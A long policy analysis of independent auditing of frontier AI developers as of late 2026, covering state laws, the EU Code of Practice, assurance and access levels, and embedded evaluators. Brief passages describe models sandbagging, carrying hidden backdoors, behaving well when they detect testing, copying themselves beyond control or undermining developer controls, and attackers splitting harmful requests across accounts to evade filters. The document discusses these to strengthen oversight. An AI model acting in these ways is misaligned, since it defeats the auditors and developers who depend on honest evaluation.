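On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which govern the people who carry out AI audits. No developer needs an audit to do business in California, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), though headlines such as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* can give the opposite impression.

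AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition could include some work under the Accord, if the auditor examines controls that a company also needs under SB 53. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of organisations with a state credential.

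One of the laws lets a voluntary audit count towards reducing a company's liability when AI causes harm. This might be a stronger incentive than the fines, depending on how much weight courts give the audit.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported the group's complaint that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still taking shape. The complaint is partly fair, since an auditor with clients in three states could end up with three sets of paperwork, but the national standards the group would rather wait for have no firm date. OpenAI supported the bills, which committed it to little because neither requires it to hire an auditor. It went further by calling on Congress to pass mandatory requirements based on what models can do.

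Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies. Virginia is at an earlier stage and has told a legislative commission to study how the state might license AI auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan.

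### The European Union's duty to use outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it allows companies to do the testing themselves. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply, is stricter. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models in addition to running their own tests, and to give those outsiders adequate access, information and time.

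Companies can skip outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model whose risks the company has already shown to be acceptable. This is reasonable for a minor update, but the company itself makes the comparison. The second is when the company has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few specialists are available, this could happen quite often, and a company might also be able to use this exception by offering unattractive terms.

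The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than any American state can impose.

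The European duty concerns tests of models, so an evaluator could satisfy the Code without ever asking whether managers had overruled the safety team.

### Bills in Congress and the Paris Call

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

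The federal proposals differ in how closely the government would be involved. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it is unclear what an evaluator would measure a company against.

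Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. It would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the risk was catastrophic and imminent, which is hard to prove before a model is released. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the override wording imprecise and would rewrite it. A broad federal override could remove Illinois's audit duty, the only one in American law.

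Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The Call does not commit companies to any particular audit. Google and Meta, which both signed the Accord, did not sign the Call, and neither did the American and Chinese governments.

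### Private auditors, government testers or both

Illinois relies on private auditors. Their number can grow with demand without a legislature having to fund new posts, and a company unhappy with one firm's schedule can go to another. Fear for their reputation should also keep auditors honest. Transparency Coalition points out that the Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

But Andersen had a strong reputation to lose and approved Enron's books anyway. A frontier AI auditor would be under more pressure than Andersen was, because a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one. Six companies signed the Accord, so an auditor that annoys two of them may lose a third of its market.

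Government testers have independent income and knowledge of secret threats, and legislators can also give them the force of law, but a testing requirement depends on their capacity to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Developers could therefore release models without a completed test whenever CAISI lacked the staff to finish on time, so they would gain from an understaffed agency. Removing the deadline would fix that, but a short-staffed agency could then hold up every release, including those that repair a dangerous flaw.

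Some officials favour a mixture of private and government oversight. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, suggested in October that private auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that officials were not "just going to sit around" until companies reported that they had done the work. This division of labour makes sense because private firms would do most of the work, backed by the threat of government enforcement.

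It also resembles how the United States certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Outside auditors would be more independent than the Boeing employees who did much of that checking, but a government that mostly reads other people's reports can lose the ability to judge them. The auditors and the government may also each be less careful because they assume the other is checking.

A mixture still seems the best of these options, provided the government employs enough testers to redo part of each audit and auditors send their findings to the government as well as the board. Illinois has auditors report to the state but gives the state no testers of its own. The federal government has testers, but the Accord gives them no right to see the auditors' findings.

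| Instrument | How binding | Who checks | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law: annual audit | Independent third party that the developer hires | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, if later | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law: evaluation. Code: outside evaluators, for signatories and with exceptions | Independent evaluators; the Commission can also test | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
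| New York RAISE Act | Law: disclosure only | No outside check required | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Law: disclosure only | No outside check required | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law for auditors; audits optional | Registered auditors, some with a state credential | Registration from 1 January 2029; the governor has brought some deadlines forward | Unregistered auditors may not do covered audits |
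| White House Accord | Pledge | Auditor or evaluator that the company hires | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | None |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | None |
| Paris Call | Pledge | Outside testers "where appropriate" | None | None |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals, not law | New federal regulator; government evaluators inside companies under the SAFE AI Act | None yet | Government could block a model |
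| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft, under revision | Evaluators without a licence | None yet | Government could block a model by proving imminent catastrophic risk in court |

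## Choosing what the audit covers and how much confidence it must give

The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026, but they must still decide how much of the company the auditor will examine and how sure the auditor must be before signing a conclusion. Both decisions come before any testing, and a poor choice on either can make an honest audit misleading. Brundage and colleagues, who give the fullest guidance so far, sort what an audit should cover by type of risk and by part of the company, and propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

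### Four kinds of risk

Intentional misuse means people using a model to do harm, for instance through cyberattacks, fraud or weapons. The claim that a model gives novices no real help towards a biological weapon falls in this category. Unintended behaviour ranges from an AI agent that permanently deletes important files to a system that resists human control, though some researchers treat loss of control as a separate category. Information security covers the theft of model weights, research or customer data, as well as sabotage of the models. The remaining category, "emergent social phenomena", covers harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

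Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the standards that an auditor might apply and found uneven coverage:

| Risk | Companies' own policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Unintended behaviour | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Information security | Full | Full | Full |
| Harm from people's interaction with AI | Partial | None | Partial |

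An auditor hired only to check compliance with California's law would therefore have no reason to look at emotional dependence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) traces part of the recent demand for outside oversight to a wave of lawsuits over harms linked to chatbots. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, and this gap in the state laws is an example. A company can close the gap by naming emotional dependence in the audit contract.

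Brundage and colleagues checked their list for gaps against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. The list covered every serious incident that involved a frontier system. The incidents it didn't cover included some involving Waymo's self-driving cars, which are highly capable but not general-purpose, and invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is a fair check for everyday harms, but it can't show whether the list would cover a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

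They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because AI does their analysis for them. An audit works best when someone can trace the harm to what one company did or failed to do. They don't object to auditing the slower changes too, and they say a reader could accept the rest of their proposal with a different list of risks.

### Models, hardware and governance

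Any of these risks can arise in several parts of a company, so Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together.

Models and systems include the filters, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and the login and security systems around the model. Nearly every developer runs many models at once, including some still in development and some smaller and cheaper than the flagship. A government agency or a large customer may also have its own version with different guardrails.

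Safety auditors have reason to count computing hardware, because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. A company that can account for nearly all of its chips' working time has little left over to train a large model it hasn't disclosed. A gap in the records might mean deception, or it might mean that managers don't know what their staff are running, which an auditor would also want to find out. The hardware matters for security as well, because a thief who gets into the servers may be able to copy the model's weights.

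Governance covers who makes safety decisions, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel free to raise problems. Examining it also helps the auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. Suppose a release checklist shows that the head of biosecurity approved a model. If interviews reveal that managers had already announced the launch date and that nobody in that post has ever refused approval, the auditor has much less reason to rely on the signature.

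### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can correctly assess the part of a company they examined and still be wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The Hugging Face breach involved OpenAI's internal models, so outside findings about its public products could all have been correct without giving any warning. Even the investigation afterwards was narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that its three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

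*Configuration drift* means that the settings change after the test, or that the test never matched the live product. If a developer loosens its biology filter to stop it blocking legitimate researchers, an earlier test result may no longer hold, even though the underlying model is the same. Providers have also switched evaluators to a compressed or weaker model at busy times without telling them. A tool called stampr-AI looks for such switches by checking whether a model's "fingerprint" has changed, but Brundage and colleagues say this kind of monitoring is at an early stage.

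Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. An attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. Academics showed that this works, and investigators later found people doing it. A test of single conversations would miss it, because the model's answer to each request might be appropriate on its own. Conversely, strong controls around a model with alarming abilities can keep the overall risk low.

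The remaining error, *boundary mismatch*, comes from judging a company's security by its public product. A developer may have excellent login security, usage limits and abuse monitoring for customers while leaving its training servers poorly guarded. At least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. If a model was safe only because of its biology filter, someone who stole its weights could run it without the filter.

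Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, even when a particular audit examines only part of it. This is a convincing warning against drawing sweeping conclusions from narrow tests, but it is less helpful as a method because nobody has a standard way to combine findings about a filter, a server room and a safety committee into one verdict. They call for research on this, perhaps building on safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe. Until such a method exists, lead auditors have to rely heavily on their own judgement.

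### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AAL measures how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor working at a high AAL could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. AALs are also separate from Access Levels, which describe what an evaluator may see and do, and from Anthropic's tiers.

The dates and costs below are estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026, and they attach very high uncertainty to the costs.

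| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Main evidence | Duration | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says about itself | Tests through an external interface, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Partial view of the model's workings; repeats of company tests; samples of logs; interviews across departments | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
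| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips; surprise inspections; several separate audit teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

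At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would almost certainly miss deliberate concealment. Their conclusions apply to one system and go out of date quickly. This work wouldn't qualify as an audit in some other fields, but Brundage and colleagues include it because it still adds something to a company's assessment of itself. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an early example.

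AAL-2 is a bigger step than the names "limited" and "moderate" suggest, because the auditor stops relying mainly on the company's word. Auditors still use documents to decide where to look, but they base their conclusions mostly on evidence they gather directly. They can catch carelessness, cherry-picked test results and policies that staff ignore, but could still miss a secret model or a long-running cover-up. AAL-2 corresponds roughly to the "reasonable assurance" that financial auditors promise.

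At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does unless someone makes a case for leaving something out, and auditors review major decisions as managers make them. The auditors could state, for example, that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. That should satisfy most people, but not someone who believes the company would exploit any opening to deceive.

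At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company has both the money and the motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think governments might need it to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Auditors might take sample chips apart to look for tampering and pay rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing.

### Why the upper levels are out of reach

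The hardest problem at AAL-3 and AAL-4 is proving that the audit has missed nothing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard with a small change to the software. Auditors would have to rule out such acts without watching everyone all the time. Rewards for whistleblowers and reliable records of what every chip was doing would help.

Auditors also need to see the information that companies most want to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, partly solve this problem by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. The company first fixes a digital fingerprint of its system and can then prove facts about that system. If it swaps in another system, the fingerprint will no longer match. These proofs still take too much computing to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security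 Institute have tried a different method, secure hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the company, but only with small systems outside live use.

Even a complete check goes out of date, so the upper levels need constant monitoring. Embedded evaluators are a less technical way to provide some of that monitoring, and American regulators already use people in similar roles at the biggest banks and at nuclear plants. Anthropic's promise of an ongoing arrangement could become a step towards AAL-3, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to examine.

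The forecast for AAL-2 already looks optimistic. It depended on companies and auditors agreeing on methods and ways to protect trade secrets, and by December 2026 they had made only partial progress. The two embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe, METR's pilot at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation, went deeper than usual on a narrow subject, but AAL-2 requires months of work across much of the company.

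### Which level to ask for

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier system and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. "Leading" might, for example, mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They also want those companies to start trying AAL-3 methods now, since their models will probably pose the greatest risks first.

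They argue that a deeper audit makes sense only where a wrong conclusion would do serious damage or the company has a strong motive to cut corners, because it takes more of everyone's time and exposes more secrets. They aren't more precise because nobody yet knows how fast the risks will grow or how many competent auditors there will be. If everyone demanded AAL-3 audits right away, auditors would be tempted to sell worse audits under that name.

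The weak point is the minimum level, AAL-1, at which an auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. That may be enough for a customer worried about honest mistakes. AAL-2 seems a more sensible minimum for a claim about biological weapons, where a wrong answer could kill many people. The extra few hundred thousand dollars is small compared with the revenue of any company that Illinois would count as large.

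Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access helps with some audit tasks more than others. They trained small AI programs to act as auditors, then varied how much of a target model each could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. More questions and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether simple classifiers treated two groups differently, but access was decisive in detecting that a developer had reported a false response. When the programs tried to spot lies by four large language models, most of the benefit of access came from the first internal layer they could read, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

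The auditors were simulated, and two of the three tasks used very small models, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a frontier company. But a higher AAL means more access, time and effort together, and Goyal and colleagues give good reason to think that some audits need more of only one. An auditor who can't get deep access might negotiate for more computing power instead. Along with its AAL, an audit report should list the access, time and other resources the auditor had for each main claim.

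### The biological-weapons claim at AAL-1 and AAL-2

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a real example of such a claim. The AI developer asked novices to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. They had help from either a pre-release version of Beam or another model, Kimi K3, without knowing which. Reflection scored the plans against 14 elements that a workable laboratory protocol should contain, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, Reflection said it could conclude only that neither model offers novices material help.

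That doesn't follow. A small sample with an outlier is a reason to say the trial couldn't settle the question. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but it can't by itself show that neither helps.

To check such a claim at AAL-1, an auditor would need:

- several weeks of access to more than one version of the model, including its written reasoning, with the biology filters both on and off
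- a set of biology tasks that the company has never seen, and enough time for some red-teaming with the filters on
- the company's own study, including who counted as a novice, how many took part and how staff scored the results
- an overview of the safeguards, and interviews with key staff about who is responsible for them
- a signed statement that the tested model is the one on sale

The auditor could then write that several weeks of testing found no serious help for novices, and that this conclusion depends on the company's statement about which model it sells. They could also point out the faulty inference about the small sample, which requires statistical sense but no privileged access.

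At AAL-2 the auditor would also need:

- the ability to remove every safeguard, and enough of a view inside the model to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test
- the raw results of the novice study, outlier included, and the means to repeat a sample of the company's other biology tests
- a statistical check that the live model matches the tested one
- records of computing use and a list of other versions, especially any that staff or selected customers use without the filters
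- the documents behind the release decision, records of past incidents, and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff
- evidence of how well the company protects the weights
- a biosecurity specialist, whom the lead auditor could bring in as a subcontractor

This auditor could say that the company ran its tests as described, reported them fairly, and followed its own rules when it released the model. Each of the four abstraction errors would be less likely, though not impossible. The auditor could still miss a dangerous version outside the sample.

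An AAL-2 audit would not necessarily settle how much AI helps novices with biological work. The published description of AAL-2 doesn't require a new trial with human participants, and full access to an existing study can't make up for that study's weaknesses. Even Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers attempted a three-day laboratory procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT. One more person succeeded in the ChatGPT group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Results also depend on the task, and AI helped novices much more in the computer-based tests of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

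The audit report should give separate judgements on whether the company told the truth about its evidence and whether that evidence supports the claim. A reader who sees only "AAL-2" could easily mistake the first judgement for the second.

### Are whole-company audits too broad for small teams?

A team of five can test a model thoroughly, but it can't also inspect data centres, read a year of meeting notes and judge a company's culture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope at AAL-2 and above as the widest its authors have seen anyone propose. Breadth can also make the results less reliable. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variation.

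Brundage and colleagues reply that no single team has to do everything. A lead auditor can hire specialists, or several organisations can form a consortium, and an individual audit may cover just one area as long as other audits cover the rest. Different parts of the work can also run on different schedules. Safety culture changes slowly enough for a yearly or half-yearly review, a new release needs its own check, and software can monitor the settings that change every day.

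Dividing the work among teams addresses the problem of skills better than the problem of responsibility. If each team covers its own area, someone has to notice when an area, such as the internal models, is left out. The lead auditor does this within a single audit, but nobody yet has that job across separate audits, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that accountability can get lost when many organisations share the work. A small team can still do a valuable narrow audit, as one METR employee did at Anthropic, provided the report states plainly which parts of the company it leaves out.

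Small developers have a related complaint. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might drop a product because they can't cope with even a basic audit, and they mention letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. The burden may be lighter than it looks for a company with a single system and few other activities, because an AAL-1 audit of that system covers most of the company. But the fee of several hundred thousand dollars could still hurt a start-up badly.

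### Does a numbered scale invite box-ticking?

Once companies start advertising AAL-2, managers may ask for the cheapest audit that earns the label. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and cite Goodhart's Law, the observation that when a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure and neglect its purpose. Certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 also gives grounds for concern because, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, auditors check that a company has processes for managing AI, but not whether its staff understand what they are doing.

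Brundage and colleagues argue that the goals of an audit should stay fixed while the methods keep changing. This is one reason to let auditors choose their own tests and change the scope. Auditors would also withhold their test questions from the company, and the proposed oversight body could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access.

These measures would make the tests harder to game. A company could more easily inflate the assurance level it claims, because the levels are loosely defined. AAL-2 calls for "samples" of logs without saying how many, so a company could hand over a few dozen entries and claim to comply. The paper that proposes the levels describes them as preliminary sketches. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, writes that the paper "provides only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail. But more detail would also give companies more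 boxes to tick, so tighter definitions would make the levels harder to inflate but the tests somewhat easier to game.

As a workable compromise, auditors can list which of a level's conditions they met, which they missed and why, and the contract can bar the company from quoting the level without that list. Haste may be the biggest danger in the short run. Brundage warns against auditors producing many low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines, and the Accord's signatories all face the same deadline. A company that can't arrange a proper AAL-2 audit in time would do better to commission an honest AAL-1 audit of its riskiest system, which may well be one the public can't use.

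## Negotiating what auditors may see and publish

A company and its auditor can agree on the scope of an audit and still disagree about which systems the auditor may access, which employees it may question and what the report may contain. Companies worry that auditors will pass trade secrets to a rival, and auditors worry that the company will redact the evidence for conclusions they have signed. Researchers have worked out fairly detailed terms for access to models. For access to staff and for publication, the best guides so far are the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, which differ a good deal between the two companies.

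### Access to the model, information about it, and time

The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define that in practical terms. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it by separating what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

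A company that gives outsiders no access before release avoids the security risk of sharing the model, but outsiders can then find dangers only after customers have it. Black-box access, the next level up, lets evaluators query the unreleased model but see only its outputs. The company can make this more useful by supplying a version trained without refusals, letting evaluators switch off the filters, and showing them the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Evaluators checking the claim about novices and biological weapons could then tell whether the model refuses to help or doesn't know how. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how well they choose their prompts. Black-box tests are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

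Grey-box access lets evaluators see or change part of how the model works. They might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, black-box evaluators need about 30,000 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing it, while evaluators who can read the probabilities may need far fewer. They might also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. If a little extra training in virology let the model pass tasks it had failed, someone who stole the weights could probably bring out the same ability. Grey-box access also carries greater security risks than black-box access. A skilled evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its design from log-probabilities, and notes on how to get past a filter would help an attacker who stole them.

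With white-box access, evaluators can read and change the model's internal state, retrain it towards any goal they choose, and test the filters separately. This gives them the best chance of finding a dangerous ability that the model doesn't show in its answers, or signs that it is doing badly on purpose. A dishonest evaluator would also have the best chance of reconstructing the model with this access. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

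Researchers define "grey-box" and "black-box" access differently. Brundage and colleagues count access to a model's written reasoning as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. A company could promise "grey-box access" and provide only the written reasoning to an evaluator who expected to fine-tune the model. The contract should therefore list each specific kind of access, such as fine-tuning.

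A company can share information about the model's training data, the settings of the live product, the company's own tests and the model's safeguards, and for each it can give a brief outline, a fuller description or nearly everything. At the low end, OpenAI once only assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. Such an assurance would have been little use in Reflection's novice study, where the evaluator needed to know about the small sample and the outlier.

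The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during it that the results no longer apply.

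More of one kind of access can only partly make up for less of another. Access to log-probabilities saves evaluators some time because they learn more from each attempt. But a thousand pages of documents delivered on Monday are nearly useless if the report is due on Friday, and even perfect documents won't reveal a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about.

### The Access Levels and the EU's standard

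Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three Access Levels (ALs) and match each to a standard that the Code mentions.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier checkpoints, versions without refusals, written reasoning and filters that evaluators can switch off | Mostly outlines and assurances, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
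| AL2 | Grey-box, adding log-probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Adds the company's test methods and more settings of the live product | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Adds full test reports, the contents of training data, filter thresholds and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

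The match is their reading of the Code, which they accept is open to interpretation, and they warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. It also fits poorly with what companies do, because "best practice" is supposed to mean what model providers already accept, and a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls well short of AL1. A company that offered AL1 would be doing better than much of the industry.

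Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. AL2 seems a better starting point than AL1 for the biological-weapons claim, because a thief would try to fine-tune the model. The ALs are separate from the AI Assurance Levels. They cover tests of models rather than whole companies, so they don't settle whether an auditor may interview the head of biosecurity or publish what that person said.

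### How companies can protect their secrets

The usual technical safeguard is a restricted interface. The model stays on the company's servers, and evaluators send commands and get back the internal values they request, but never the weights. For documents, a company can set up a reading room on its premises with escorts and vetted visitors, an arrangement financial and medical regulators often use. It can also issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each evaluator to the files the job requires, and log every file anyone opens. Charnock and colleagues also mention secure enclaves, hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, but these still require everyone involved to be online at the same time and do not yet run reliably at scale.

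OpenAI used some of the simpler methods in the summer of 2026, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring for three weeks. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. METR and Redwood still described their access as deep.

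Companies have some reason to be careful about what they share with auditors. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left open by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. It also limits what its own staff know. Its February account of its safeguards (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

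These incidents strengthen the case for keeping material on the company's servers and devices, so that attackers can't steal it from an evaluator. But thieves have also taken research from the companies themselves, so the incidents don't show that secrets are safer if outsiders see nothing.

Locks and logs can't stop an evaluator from remembering how one company trains its models while working for another. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that companies and evaluators had discussed two remedies: having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. The first would make frank conversations with staff difficult. The second is more reasonable for individuals, but applying it to a whole organisation would do harm, because there are so few qualified evaluators and those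 who see several companies can tell which one is unusually careless. Anthropic and METR found a better compromise, in which an internal wall prevents METR colleagues from seeing the embedded team's work on Anthropic, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

All of these safeguards take staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle the evaluators' requests, as companies in other industries do. This would save evaluators from having to contact several departments to get access, as long as that person doesn't also decide whom they may talk to.

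### The case for working inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators, unlike others, could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees directly. With that access, they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

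Apollo Research, a British evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems, made a more detailed case later that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argued that tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late. Companies often use a model internally long before that, and a misaligned one could set up copies of itself that nobody controls or corrupt the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its uses and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also behave well in a test because it can tell it is being tested. Apollo points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

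Apollo had an interest in this argument, because it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. A sceptical company might also reply that it could send outsiders early checkpoints over a secure connection, as OpenAI did when government bodies tested o3. Early checkpoints would solve the lateness problem, but they can't show how staff use a model or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives a good example of a claim that remote tests can't settle: that models never tried to undermine their developer's controls during internal use. Somebody has to look through records of that use to check it. The previously unknown vulnerabilities that METR found in its March pilot at Anthropic also support Apollo's case.

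Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect, and the biggest difference is power. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and wrote the terms with it. Examiners also have a legal right to records, whereas an embedded evaluator depends on its contract for nearly everything.

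### The October dispute over editorial control

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, as The Indian Express reported. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently shifted.

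Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until the two sides had got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators were free to disclose any major redactions.

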